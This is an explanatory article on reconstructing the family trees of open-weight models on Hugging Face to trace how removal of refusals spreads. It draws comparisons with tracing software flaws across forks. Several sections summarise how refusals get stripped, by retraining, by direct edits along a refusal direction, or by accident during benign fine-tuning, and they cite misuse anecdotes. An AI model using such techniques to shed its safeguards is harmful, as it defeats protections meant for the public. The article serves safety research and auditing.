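# Tracing the lineages of open-weight AI models to study how safety removal spreads

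## Open-weight models, their derivatives and the loss of refusals

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish such models, and other people adapt them to a language, a profession or a smaller computer. Many of these people publish their versions, which others adapt in turn. Some changes remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. One person's removal of refusals can therefore spread to many models whose makers had no part in it. To trace this spread, researchers try to reconstruct how models descend from one another, using the records uploaders leave, the models' parameters and the text the models produce.

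A language model's parameters, usually called weights, are numbers set during training. The model turns text into numbers, passes them through a long series of large matrices and turns the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. Most of the weights are the entries of those matrices. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by NPR's Huo Jingnan, compares the weights to the knobs and dials of a machine. A model with eight billion weights, at 16 bits each, fills about 16 gigabytes. Anyone who has the weights and the small files that describe how to run them has the model. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint.

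According to Hugging Face's *Xet* documentation, model files are large and binary, so anyone comparing two checkpoints has to compute the differences. They can't read the changes directly, as they could with a program's source code.

### What a hub stores for each model

People share a large share of open-weight models on the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026), a paper on measuring kinship between models, cites a count of 3,265,679 models on the Hub on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were tagged for text generation. Hugging Face stores each model in its own repository, a folder with a recorded history of changes.

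A model's weights normally come with a model card, a text file that describes the model. In its *Model Cards* documentation, Hugging Face asks uploaders to cover intended uses, limitations, training data and test results. The card starts with structured metadata that gives the licence, the languages, the datasets and, in a field named base_model, the declared parent, which is the model the uploader started from. For a merge of several models, the field takes a list. Hugging Face's software then infers one of four relations to the parent (finetune, adapter, quantized or merge), unless the uploader sets it by hand.

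These records have gaps. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found model cards for 67% of the 1.86 million models it covered. Creation dates are reliable only from 2 March 2022, when Hugging Face began to log them; every older model is listed with that date. The uploader or their software fills in the base_model field, and if it is left empty, a derivative appears to have no ancestors.

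### How people make derivatives

A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. The model it came from directly is its parent, and the first model in the family is the root. The derivative's maker always works on a copy, so the parent's files stay unchanged. The method determines what happens to the copy's weights.

Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, which can shift every weight, usually by a small amount. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that fine-tuned models tend to stay in the same region of possible weight settings as the model they started from. This is one reason a derivative's relationship to its parent remains measurable. Subtracting the parent's weights from the derivative's gives the weight difference, which shows how fine-tuning changed every weight but not why.

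An adapter leaves the parent's weights frozen and adds small trained matrices beside them. The usual method comes from *LoRA* (2021), which cut the number of trained parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. For a parent matrix W, the adapter supplies two thin matrices B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter with 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A holds about 131,000. An uploader can publish the adapter alone, as a file that is useless without its parent, or permanently add BA into W. *BaLoRA* (2026), a paper on a later variant, describes this merging as standard when a model is deployed. The merged model is an ordinary full checkpoint, and its file structure no longer shows that an adapter was used.

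Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. The simplest method averages each weight across the models. This works best when the models were fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, because their internal units stay in the same order. Networks that began from different random starting points have their units in unrelated orders, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Song and Zheng call shared initialization the most important factor in whether averaging works. Simple merges therefore tend to combine models from the same family.

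A direct weight edit applies a calculated change to a model's weights without further training. Weights outside the edit stay identical to the parent's. The Hub has no relation type for direct edits, so an edited model must appear under one of the four existing types or have no declared parent. The metadata field alone therefore cannot distinguish an edit from a fine-tune.

A quantized copy stores the same model at lower numerical precision. At 4 bits per weight, the eight-billion-weight model above shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4, small enough for many laptops. The rounding changes most weights slightly and cannot be reversed. Hugging Face advises uploaders to put quantized versions in a separate repository and link them through base_model, so one popular model can have many of these repositories linked to it. Most quantized copies have no offspring, and Laufer and colleagues note that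 they and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have any. However, some can, because the library documented on Hugging Face's *GGUF* page can load a common quantized format, expand it to full precision and train it further.

People also splice layers from different models or duplicate layers within one, and Ritch lists several such techniques. In distillation, by contrast, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, and no weights pass between them. The student may therefore behave much like its teacher without being its derivative.

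### Why the lineage is a graph and not a tree

Suppose a company publishes a chat model, R, that refuses harmful requests. One person fine-tunes R on medical text and publishes A. Another trains R until it stops refusing and publishes B. If we draw an arrow from each parent model to its children, we get a tree in which A and B each have one parent, R.

Now a third person averages A and B and publishes the result as M. Two arrows run into M, so two paths lead from it back to R. M belongs to both the medical branch and the branch without refusals. The drawing is now a graph, though it still has no loops because no model can be its own ancestor.

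If a weight is 0.40 in R, 0.46 in A and 0.30 in B, it is 0.38 in M, which is R's value plus half of A's change (+0.03) and half of B's (−0.05). M inherits half of each change B's maker made to the weights, and only testing M can show whether that is enough to end refusals. If a fourth person publishes a quantized copy of M, called Q, Q's record lists only M, so a reader has to trace back two steps to find B.

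How much this matters depends on how common merges are. Laufer and colleagues excluded merges when comparing relatives so that they could work with trees, and they describe merges as considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative. But *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) reports 11,594 merge arrows leaving text-generation models in a July 2025 snapshot of the Hub, against 22,928 fine-tuning arrows. A merge contributes at least two arrows where its parents are on record, so there are fewer merged models than merge arrows, but a tree of text models without merges still omits a substantial part of the recorded lineage.

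Biologists have the same difficulty because plants hybridize and bacteria pass genes between species. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) observes that biology's databases and software are still overwhelmingly tree-based.

### Refusal and the ways a model loses it

After initial training on huge amounts of text, a language model mostly continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. This order matters for tracing because the root of a family is often the model from before this further training, and a derivative of that root may answer everything without anyone having removed anything. Safety removal means a change to the weights that largely ends existing refusals, whether or not anyone intended it.

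Users can also get a model to stop refusing with a cleverly phrased prompt, but this doesn't change the weights, and the effect ends with the conversation. A change to the weights is included in every copy of the modified file.

An open-weight model can lose its refusals in three ways. Someone may deliberately retrain it to answer requests it used to decline, edit its weights directly, or fine-tune it for a harmless purpose and weaken the refusals by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that a little deliberate retraining could remove a model's refusals and that fine-tuning on benign data could also weaken them, to a lesser extent. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced refusal in 13 open chat models to a single direction in each model's internal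 activity, which made refusal a plausible target for a direct edit.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for other refusals, such as refusals of unclear questions. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes evidence that a model's internal representation of a request as harmful is separate from its tendency to refuse, and can remain after the model stops refusing. This is a reason for anyone tracing lineages to treat refusal as a matter of degree, since a derivative may have lost some kinds of refusal and kept others.

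An altered model is one that has undergone safety removal or inherited it from a parent. Uploaders often label such models "uncensored", or "abliterated" if the safety removal was a direct edit. The labels are voluntary. Someone whose fine-tuning accidentally weakened a model's refusals has no reason to use either label, and someone who merges or quantizes an altered model may not keep its label.

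### Why people trace altered models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot take back a downloaded copy or see what people ask it. According to WYSU, removing refusals once took time and expertise but became much easier in the months before May 2026, when the Hub listed thousands of abliterated models. Evidence of harm is mostly anecdotal, because the models run on private computers. WYSU mentions a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack, and a cybercrime forum where users discussed getting around refusals to run scam calls.

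Altered models also have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they help with cybersecurity research and with catching bad actors. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said that police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Ordinary users also complain that chatbots refuse innocuous requests. Researchers can therefore infer little from the alteration alone about what a model's maker or users want from it.

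Descent also matters for more practical reasons. A company that builds on a merged model may want to know whether any of that model's ancestors had lost its refusals. Descent is also needed to interpret a count of altered models, because a hundred of them could come from a hundred people who each removed refusals, or from one person whose model others copied ninety-nine times. A hub or developer that wanted to respond would act differently in each case.

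### Three questions about a family of models

Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from biology. A trait is an observable property of a model, such as its licence, its language or whether it refuses requests. Inheritance is the passing of a trait from parent to child. Two models have a common ancestor if their lines of descent meet in an earlier model, and a phylogeny is a reconstruction of those lines. Linguists build phylogenies too, and *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns* (2025) uses trees that join languages with a common ancestor and date the split between them. These trees are statistical estimates, with many likely histories for each family. Researchers who study AI models often have an advantage, because the ancestor may still be on the Hub, intact and available for comparison. Cebrian's study, for example, follows one trait, the ability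 to work with images, from recorded parents to recorded children.

To trace the loss of refusals through a lineage, a researcher has to establish which models are related, which of two relatives came first, and between which parent and child the refusals disappeared. These questions require different evidence. The distance between two models' weights can show that they are related, but it is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model is the parent. Even with a complete lineage graph, researchers have to test both parent and child to find out whether refusals were lost between them.

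In the example above, R refuses and B does not, so the refusals were lost between R and B. If M and Q do not refuse either, their makers may not have removed anything, since both models could have inherited the loss from B. But if B's uploader deletes it, only R, A, M and Q remain, and the refusals appear to have been lost when M was made, even though M's maker only averaged two files.

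## Software forks: how undeclared copies and their flaws were traced

Long before people copied and changed model weights, programmers did the same with one another's published code, often without recording where a copy came from. To follow a security flaw from project to project, researchers first had to find the copies. Their work is the closest precedent for tracing altered models, though the comparison fails in some important respects.

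A fork is a copy of a software project that can develop separately from the original. Some forks are rival products started by people who disagreed with the original's direction, but many are working copies in which a programmer prepares a change to send back. Programmers usually keep a project in a version control system such as Git, which records each saved change as a commit. Git identifies every commit by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the commit's contents, including the hash of the previous commit. Two repositories that contain the same commit hash therefore share that commit and all the history leading up to it, even if they have different names or are hosted in different places.

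GitHub, the largest public host of software projects, has a fork button that copies a repository and records the original. But a programmer can also download a repository with Git and upload the copy as a new project, in which case GitHub records no parent. GitHub hosts several full copies of the Linux kernel's history that have no recorded parent, because kernel developers work mostly outside GitHub and copy repositories with Git itself. Models on Hugging Face with an empty base_model field likewise have no recorded parent.

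### Counting forks without the host's labels

Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli (2020), in *Forking Without Clicking*, measured how many forks GitHub's own records miss. They compared three definitions:

- A declared fork is a repository that someone made with the host's fork function.
- Two repositories are shared-commit forks if at least one commit appears in the histories of both.
- Two repositories are shared-root forks if each history includes a moment when the project's complete set of files and folders was identical to the other's, even if no commits match. This catches people who work on the same project through different version control systems.

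The histories came from Software Heritage, a public archive of source code that then covered more than 90 million projects, and GitHub's fork records came from a dataset called GHTorrent. The two sources had 41.4 million non-empty repositories in common. Of these, 18.5 million (44.7%) belonged to a family of declared forks, counting originals as well as copies. Using shared commits to identify forks raised the number to 20.1 million (48.4%), and using shared root directories raised it to 25.3 million (61.1%). GitHub's labels therefore missed between 1.6 million and 6.8 million repositories.

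That range is wide because nobody had checked at scale which of these pairs developers would call forks, and Pietri and colleagues declined to say which definition was better. They ruled out an even looser definition, which required only a matching subfolder, because any two projects that had copied in the same third-party library would count as related.

Shared history also lacks some of the information in a declared record, which links each fork to exactly one parent. A shared commit doesn't show which of two repositories came first. Two repositories can also be linked through a third without sharing any history themselves. For example, if B's owner joined two unrelated projects, B can share history with both A and C while A and C have nothing in common. When the researchers grouped repositories through such chains, the largest group based on shared commits was 17 times the size of the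 largest declared family, and the largest based on shared root directories was 157 times the size. When they counted only groups in which every repository shared history with every other, the largest shared-commit group was about as big as the largest declared family. Sorting models into families by linking similar pairs can likewise group unrelated models together.

### Following a flaw through shared history

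Researchers can use the shared history of forks to trace a flaw. Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Did You Forkget It?*, using the shared-commit definition of a fork and a public database that lists the commits that introduced and fixed many known flaws.

One of their examples is PANDA, a program analysis tool that began as a fork of the machine emulator QEMU and was then developed separately for over a decade. QEMU had a serious flaw that its developers eventually fixed. The database covered QEMU's commits but not those added to PANDA after the split, so a search for PANDA's current version would have missed the flaw. Lefeuvre and colleagues instead put all the histories into one graph. Their program starts at the commit that introduced a flaw and marks every later commit in every repository as vulnerable, until it reaches the fix. PANDA's history doesn't include the fix,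 so its latest version stays marked.

The method started from 7,162 repositories with known flaws and found 2.2 million forks on 312 hosting sites. About 1.7 million appeared to be unpatched in their latest version. That figure is probably much too high, because many maintainers had copied a fix by hand in a way the method did not recognize. In a sample of popular forks with severe flaws, only 41% of the method's alarms were correct. After the researchers added a way to recognize most hand-copied fixes, 195 pairs of a fork and a flaw remained. A manual check found that 135 of them (69%) were truly unpatched. One fork accounted for 100 of the pairs. Nine of the 13 responses from maintainers confirmed the flaw.

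### Flaws in copied files

Copied libraries, which Pietri and colleagues deliberately left out, also spread flaws. A programmer who needs to read PNG images can copy the source files of libpng, a graphics library, into a project and never look at them again. If libpng's developers later fix a flaw, the copy still has it. In *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software*, Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2022) gave the name "orphan vulnerabilities" to flaws that remain in copied code after someone has fixed them in another project.

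They searched World of Code, which holds nearly all public source code and indexes every version of every file by its hash. Their tool starts from the commit that fixed a flaw and collects the file's earlier versions, which presumably contain the flaw, and its later versions, which presumably do not. It then finds every project that ever contained one of the earlier versions and checks which version each one has now. A project whose current file matches neither list goes into an "unclear" group. The table gives the results for three of the four flaws they studied.

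| Flaw | Year of the fix | Projects with a vulnerable version | Projects with a fixed version | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, in the encryption library OpenSSL | 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 |
| A critical flaw in libpng | 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 |
| A flaw that can crash OpenSSL servers | 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 |

Nearly all the projects that still had the notorious Heartbleed flaw had been dormant since before it was fixed. The libpng flaw was far less famous, and more than three years after its fix, about three quarters of the projects that still had the file had a version from before the fix. The count of 458 repaired projects is certainly too low. The researchers opened ten projects from the unclear group, where the hash had shown only that the file was different, and found that eight had fixed the flaw in their own way.

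The number of affected projects also depends on whether forks are counted separately. For the 2021 OpenSSL flaw, the count fell from 1,614 to 132 when the researchers grouped forks of the same project.

Reid, Rahkema and Walden repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain* (2023). They began with 3,615 flaws, each fixed by changing a single file. Other projects had copied 3,014 of the vulnerable files, producing just over three million copies in about 719,000 projects. Of these copies, 94.4% had never changed, only 3.3% had been replaced by a fixed version from the original project, and 2.3% had changed in some other way.

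Of the affected projects, 71% had a single author, and most of those on GitHub had no stars (the site's equivalent of a "like"), so many probably have no users at risk. The study also counted every version before the fix as vulnerable, including any that predated the flaw, and did not test whether a project used the faulty code. Its numbers are therefore a better measure of how long old files last than of how many programs someone could attack.

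Repairs were often slow, when they happened at all. Reid, Rahkema and Walden found that repaired copies took an average of 459 days to fix. Half took less than 80 days, but a quarter took more than 560. In projects with at least 100 stars, half of the repaired flaws had lasted more than three years, although the researchers had expected popular projects to be faster.

The most recent large study, *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026), found 17,314 commits that had copied vulnerable files. It estimated that 47% to 84% of the copies were later repaired. The lower figure counts only exact copies of the official fix, and the higher one counts any edit that replaced the vulnerable version. Both are far above the 3.3% in the 2023 study, though part of the gap may be because the 2026 study counted copying commits and the earlier one counted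 individual files. Repairs were slow here too, taking a median of 640 days where the delay could be measured. One flaw copied from the compression library zlib stayed in PointCloudLibrary for nearly nine years.

He and colleagues also examined how often programmers record where a copied file came from. In a sample of 690,500 copying events, 4.3% had a usable pointer to the source, and 2.0% also identified the version. Standard security tools depend on such records. GitHub's Dependabot, which warns projects about vulnerable components, reads the list of components a project declares. It had not flagged the libpng flaw in any of the projects Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus examined closely, although it had reported other problems in several of them.

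### Where models differ from software

Hashes work well on software because people tend to copy whole files without changing them. They can also identify some copied models. *ZipLLM* (2025), a paper on saving storage space, reports that about 1.18 million of 5.6 million model files on Hugging Face were exact duplicates of others, often because users had re-uploaded a model unchanged. About a third of all repositories had at least one such file. A hash is therefore enough to find exact copies of an altered model, even under a new name.

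Exact file matching is not enough to trace most derivatives. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024), a study of copied code, notes that exact matching misses copies with slight changes. In software this makes the count of copies too low, but fine-tuning can change almost every weight in a model, so a whole-file hash finds no match. Hashing smaller pieces helps in some cases. *TensorDex* (2026) explains that with a whole-file hash, one changed byte hides everything else that two files share, whereas a separate hash for each tensor (a single array of weights, such as one matrix) still finds the identical parts. This should work for a direct edit that leaves some matrices untouched. Full fine-tuning or quantization may leave no identical matrices, and researchers then have to measure how far apart the weights are.

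Shared commits are also little help in tracing a fine-tuned model to its parent. Developers usually upload the model to the Hub as new files in a new repository, so its recorded history begins with the upload and may include no intermediate versions connecting it to the parent.

Merged models also need different treatment from merged code. Lefeuvre and colleagues count a merged version of a program as fixed if either version that went into it was fixed. This is reasonable for code because a merge normally keeps the repaired lines, although the researchers acknowledge that a programmer can discard them while resolving a conflict. The rule does not hold when someone averages a model that refuses with one that does not.

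Copied software and altered models differ most in why the trait is there. Hardly anyone copies a library to obtain its security flaw, whereas people often copy a model to end its refusals. Programmers do often copy code to change it, however. Among 3,660 copying commits with a stated reason, He and colleagues found that 23% embedded another project's code because the original was broken, slow to change or unresponsive.

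An orphan vulnerability starts in the original project and passes to everyone who copied the file before the fix. Safety removal typically starts in a derivative, while the root model still refuses harmful requests, and it can start more than once in a family, so the search has to include derivatives as well as the root. It can also be easier to find, because uploaders advertise many altered models as "uncensored", while vulnerable software carries no such label. Someone who later quantizes or merges an altered model without knowing its history, however, is in much the same position as the programmer with an old copy of libpng.

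A fix to the original software or model does not reach the copies automatically. A libpng user has to bring in the new file. If a model's developer releases a version with stronger refusals, existing derivatives do not change, and their makers would usually have to repeat the fine-tuning or the merge on the new weights. That is much more work than replacing a file, and software maintainers often don't do even that. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus offered a ready-made patch to the maintainers of 82 projects with the libpng flaw. Seven accepted it, one upgraded to a newer libpng, two chose to keep the vulnerable code, and the rest did not reply while the researchers waited, which was two weeks at most.

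Better-maintained projects responded more often. When Reid, Rahkema and Walden wrote to popular projects that published a contact for security reports, half had dealt with the flaw within a month. The maintainers of Sony's version of the Linux kernel for its Xperia phones fixed two flaws within days of hearing from Lefeuvre and colleagues. A similar warning could help someone who had unknowingly merged an altered model, but a person who removed the refusals on purpose would already know about the change.

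## The declared family trees of 1.86 million models

Anyone who wants to warn the maker of a merged model about an altered ancestor first has to find out which models the merged model descends from. The easiest evidence to get is the Hub's records, in which uploaders can name a model's parent. In August 2025, Laufer and colleagues published family trees, based on these records, of the 1.86 million models then on the Hub. Cebrian used the same data to study how the ability to work with images spread. The trees show how large and deep some families are, but they contain only what uploaders declared, and most models have no declared parent.

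### From records to family trees

Laufer and colleagues paged through the Hub's lists of models, at most 1,000 entries at a time, without needing to download any weights. They saved each model's structured record, which includes its name, creation date, download count, task and tags. If an uploader has named a parent, one of the tags gives the parent's name and the relation, such as fine-tune or adapter. The researchers turned each of these tags into an arrow in the graph, then requested the model cards one by one. Without the cards, the whole dataset takes up about 500 megabytes, roughly a thirtieth of the size of a single model with eight billion weights.

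IBM's language model Granite 3.1 has one of the smaller trees, with 146 recorded descendants, 18 of which are listed as its direct children. Thirteen of the 18 are quantized copies with no recorded descendants. The other five are fine-tunes, and two of those are the ancestors of the remaining 128 models, which extend the tree to five generations. If the more prolific of these two fine-tunes had lost its refusals, dozens of later models could have inherited the loss. A loss in one of the quantized copies would not have spread to other models, as far as the records show.

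Some families are much deeper, with nearly 40 generations between the root and the latest model. To measure depth, Laufer and colleagues treated each merge as the child of only the first parent on its list. This can hide the link that matters for refusals. In the earlier example, M is the average of A, which refuses harmful requests, and B, which does not. If M's maker listed A first, this method places M only in the medical branch and drops its link to B, the altered parent.

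### Comparing relatives by their descriptions

Laufer and colleagues used the text of each model's record as a stand-in for the DNA that biologists compare between relatives. They compared the records with a standard method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which turns each record into a list of numbers, one for each common word or pair of words in the whole collection. Each number is the count of that term in the record divided by the share of all records that contain the term, so rare terms weigh more. The similarity of two records is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the records have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms.

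Suppose a hub has only four records. The record of the root, R, contains the terms "transformers" (a software library) and "gemma" (a licence). The records of R's two fine-tunes, A and B, both contain "transformers" and "apache-2.0" (another licence). The fourth model is unrelated, and its record contains "diffusers" and "mit". Three of the four records contain "transformers", so that term gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33. The weight of "apache-2.0" is 2, and that of "gemma" is 4. The cosine is 1 between A and B, 0.18 between R and either fine-tune, and 0 between the unrelated model and any of the others.

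A and B have identical records here, even though A's maker trained it on medical text and B's maker trained it to stop refusing. Laufer and colleagues' "genetic similarity" measure compares descriptions of models, so two models with very different weights can score 1, and a quantized copy with an empty card can score low against the model it was made from.

To compare relatives, the researchers kept only fine-tuning links and left out merges, adapters and quantized copies. This gave them 191,072 parent-child pairs and about 120 million sibling pairs, from which they drew samples. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs, and the resemblance weakened as more generations separated them. But siblings were more alike than parent and child. If each fine-tune changed its parent's record at random, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because they would differ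 by two sets of changes instead of one. People who fine-tune the same model must therefore tend to make the same changes. The pattern held for all six combinations of three similarity measures and two kinds of text, the records and the cards.

Part of the resemblance between siblings may come from the way the Hub stores its records. A fine-tune's record has a tag naming its parent, so siblings share a tag that the parent lacks. TF-IDF can give that tag a lot of weight because few records contain any given name. Siblings' cards may also look alike because the same training software wrote them. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Measuring changes in a single trait, such as the licence, avoids most of these problems.

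### Traits that change mostly in one direction

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 links and found that they differed in 14.98% of them. Between any two licences, changes in one direction usually far outnumbered changes in the other. They found an order of the 20 most common licences that matched 84% of all the changes. If changes had no preferred direction, any order would match only about half of them.

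Restrictive licences written by AI companies mostly came before permissive ones in this order. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence agreement. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such conditions. Laufer and colleagues add in the abstract of the conference version that this drift often violates the parent's licence. A restriction on use can therefore disappear from the records within one generation, even if it still applies legally.

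Derivatives also listed fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly only English. Where both parent and child had a model card, the child's was about 5,000 characters shorter on average, or roughly half as long. This makes it harder to trace altered models through their descriptions, since a sentence about removed refusals in one model's card may be missing from its descendants' cards.

Laufer and colleagues did not measure refusal, so their results can't show whether it follows the same pattern. If it does, a trait that two siblings share is weak evidence that they inherited it. Two people who start from the same refusing model may independently remove its refusals. A method that looks for the history with the fewest changes could then wrongly place a single loss in a common ancestor. This error is most likely when the real parent is no longer available for testing.

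To check whether models lose refusal more readily than they regain it, a researcher would need to compare how often the children of refusing models are altered with how often the children of altered models refuse. Raw counts could mislead if one group is much larger. Suppose 10,000 derivatives have refusing parents, 200 have altered parents, and 5% of each group differ from their parent in this trait. There would be 500 losses and only 10 recoveries, even though both changes were equally likely. The same caution applies to the licence results, which rest on the number of changes in each direction.

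### How many parents are missing

The share of models with a declared parent is low and appears to have fallen as the Hub grew. In an undated snapshot from Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a search tool hosted on the Hub, 336,632 models had parent information and 550,293 did not, a share of 37.95%. The snapshot probably predates Laufer and colleagues' data, since it covers fewer models. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, put the share below 30%. The newest figure is from *TensorDex*, which found usable parent information for 25.8% of the 2,751,212 models on the Hub in March 2026.

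In the *TensorDex* data, parent information was missing for over 88% of the little-downloaded models that make up most of the Hub, and for 54.3% of the most-downloaded fifth. None of these counts lists altered models separately, so it is unclear whether their uploaders name parents more or less often than others do.

Not every model with a blank parent field has a parent. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) counted nearly 400,000 empty models among the 1.8 million on the Hub, and about 550,000 more with no metadata except a name. Root models also have no parent to declare, but they are a small minority. *TensorDex* puts base models at 0.4% of the Hub, and *HuggingGraph* puts them at 8.5% of the models in its graph.

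Declared parents can also be wrong. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper about a tool for checking parentage, describes the parent field as optional and unverified, and says Hugging Face once asked volunteers to propose missing entries by hand. According to *TensorDex*, users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that obscure the true lineage. If someone fine-tunes a model whose refusals were removed but copies the original model's card, the new card could name the original as the parent. The refusals would then appear to have been lost during the fine-tuning, one step later than they were. Comparing weights can expose some of these errors.

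Researchers can fill some of the blanks from the text of the cards. Rahman and colleagues used software to search for phrases such as "fine-tuned from Llama-2". *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a test of this approach on 2,055 known pairs of derivative and parent. The text of the derivative's card, excluding the structured metadata at the top, named the correct parent in 54.3% of cases. When it did, the correct parent was nearly always the first model mentioned. The success rate is probably lower for models whose parents are unknown, because an uploader who skips the metadata field may not write much of a card either.

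Even when the parent is known, the record often leaves out how the derivative was made. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for the method and for the licence were blank. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. The predictions raised the number of lines of descent they could trace by method from 31,795 to 131,788. But this approach is unlikely to identify abliterated models, because a direct edit can change the weights without changing the settings.

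### What else the records leave out

Estimates of the share of models without a model card vary. Horwitz and colleagues put it at over 50% in one passage and over 60% in another, while Laufer and colleagues found 33%. The lower figure is probably better because it comes from a direct count of 1,247,149 cards. A model with a card may still be barely documented, though, since the shortest card was 11 characters long.

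Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used existing software to generate an AI bill of materials for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable file that lists a model's identity, licence, training data, known limitations and similar information. The same software scored the files for completeness, and the average was 54.31 out of 100. The files nearly always identified the model, and 73.14% gave a licence, but only 39.35% named a dataset and 9.76% had any assessment of safety risks. Just 211 contained a description that was more than placeholder text.

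These figures may make the documentation look worse than it is, because the software probably missed some text. Several fields, including intended use, were empty for all 97,940 models, although Hugging Face specifically asks uploaders for that information. The study also doesn't report how often uploaders named the parent model. Still, its findings suggest that an automated search for altered models can't rely on uploaders' statements about safety, even among models that people download.

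### Deleted and renamed parents

A declared parent is only a name in a text field, and the model with that name may no longer exist. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models that others had used as a source, or 4.8%, had been deleted. One was a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, and its deletion broke 3,038 references. The researchers added it back to their graph by hand and restored its links.

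Dropping the missing model from the data would have made its thousands of children look like unrelated roots. Keeping an empty point with the model's name preserves the family's shape, but not the evidence of how the model behaved. In the earlier example, M's record can still list B after B is deleted. A researcher can then see that M had two parents, but can't test whether B refused unless a copy of B survives.

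Renaming a model can cause similar trouble. Its children's records may still contain the old name, so a program searching for an exact match will report the parent as missing. If some children's records give the old name and others give the new one, a single family can also appear as two.

Models are deleted often enough that the date of a snapshot matters. Between 25 June and 15 July 2025, Rahman and colleagues recorded about 3,843 new models and 779 deletions a day, or one deletion for every five additions. They attribute deletions to licensing problems, privacy concerns and uploaders' own decisions, such as replacing an outdated version. A researcher who starts collecting records after a model is removed may never learn that it existed, but saving the records every day can preserve its name and declared parents.

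### How each study's choices affect what it can show

Horwitz and colleagues built their graph, the Model Atlas, from 1.3 million models. They inspected the 800 largest groups by hand and filled in missing parents, then removed every model that still had no recorded parent or child, which left about 400,000. An altered model with a blank parent field could therefore appear in the graph only if it belonged to a large group or if someone had listed it as another model's parent.

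Their graph also shows that a list of a root's direct children is not enough to trace language models. Over 96% of the image-processing models they analysed were one step from the root, compared with only 55% of language models, and more than 5% of language models were at least five steps away. For half of the models with offspring, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself, so an altered model's own download count can be a poor guide to how many people use its weights.

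Rahman and colleagues included datasets as well as models in their graph, which has 402,654 points and 462,524 arrows. The datasets could help connect altered models from different families. Two people might use the same dataset to remove refusals from a Llama model and a Qwen model, which have no common ancestor, and a graph of models alone would not connect them. But the dataset links need checking, because most of the ten "datasets" the study ranks as most widely used have the names of well-known models, such as TinyLlama-1.1B-v1.0. Several of the counts are also exactly 300, which looks more like a limit in the data collection than a real total.

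Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, measured downloads to study who has influence over open models. They excluded models that had fewer than 200 downloads or were no longer public, leaving 851,000 of 1.88 million models but 97.6% of all downloads. Trained annotators then identified the parents of 2,875 of the most popular models, which avoids many of the gaps in the Hub's records but covers only about half of all downloads. For some calculations, the researchers credited a derivative's downloads to the developer of its base model. This is a reasonable way to measure Meta's or Alibaba's influence, but it would credit Meta with downloads of a Llama model whose refusals someone else had removed, and hide who removed them.

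In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) studied which companies' language models other developers build on. They tracked about 1,500 prominent models and counted a derivative only if its record named one of these as the parent and it had more than five downloads. A fine-tune of an altered model would usually fail the first condition, because its declared parent would not be on the list. They also excluded models repackaged in GGUF or MLX, two formats for running models on one's own computer. They attribute an outlier in June 2024 mostly to spam that got through the filter.

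The table shows how these choices apply to the earlier example if every uploader declared the correct parents, the models are still public, and R is on Lambert and Brand's list.

| Study | Treatment of B (the altered fine-tune), M (the merge) and Q (M's quantized copy) |
|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues, comparison of relatives | Includes B but omits M and Q |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Includes all three |
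| Rahman and colleagues | Includes all three, and B's training data if its record names the dataset |
| Longpre and colleagues | Includes each model with at least 200 downloads, but may credit its downloads to R's developer |
| Lambert and Brand | Includes B if it has more than five downloads, but omits M and Q because their declared parents are not on the list |

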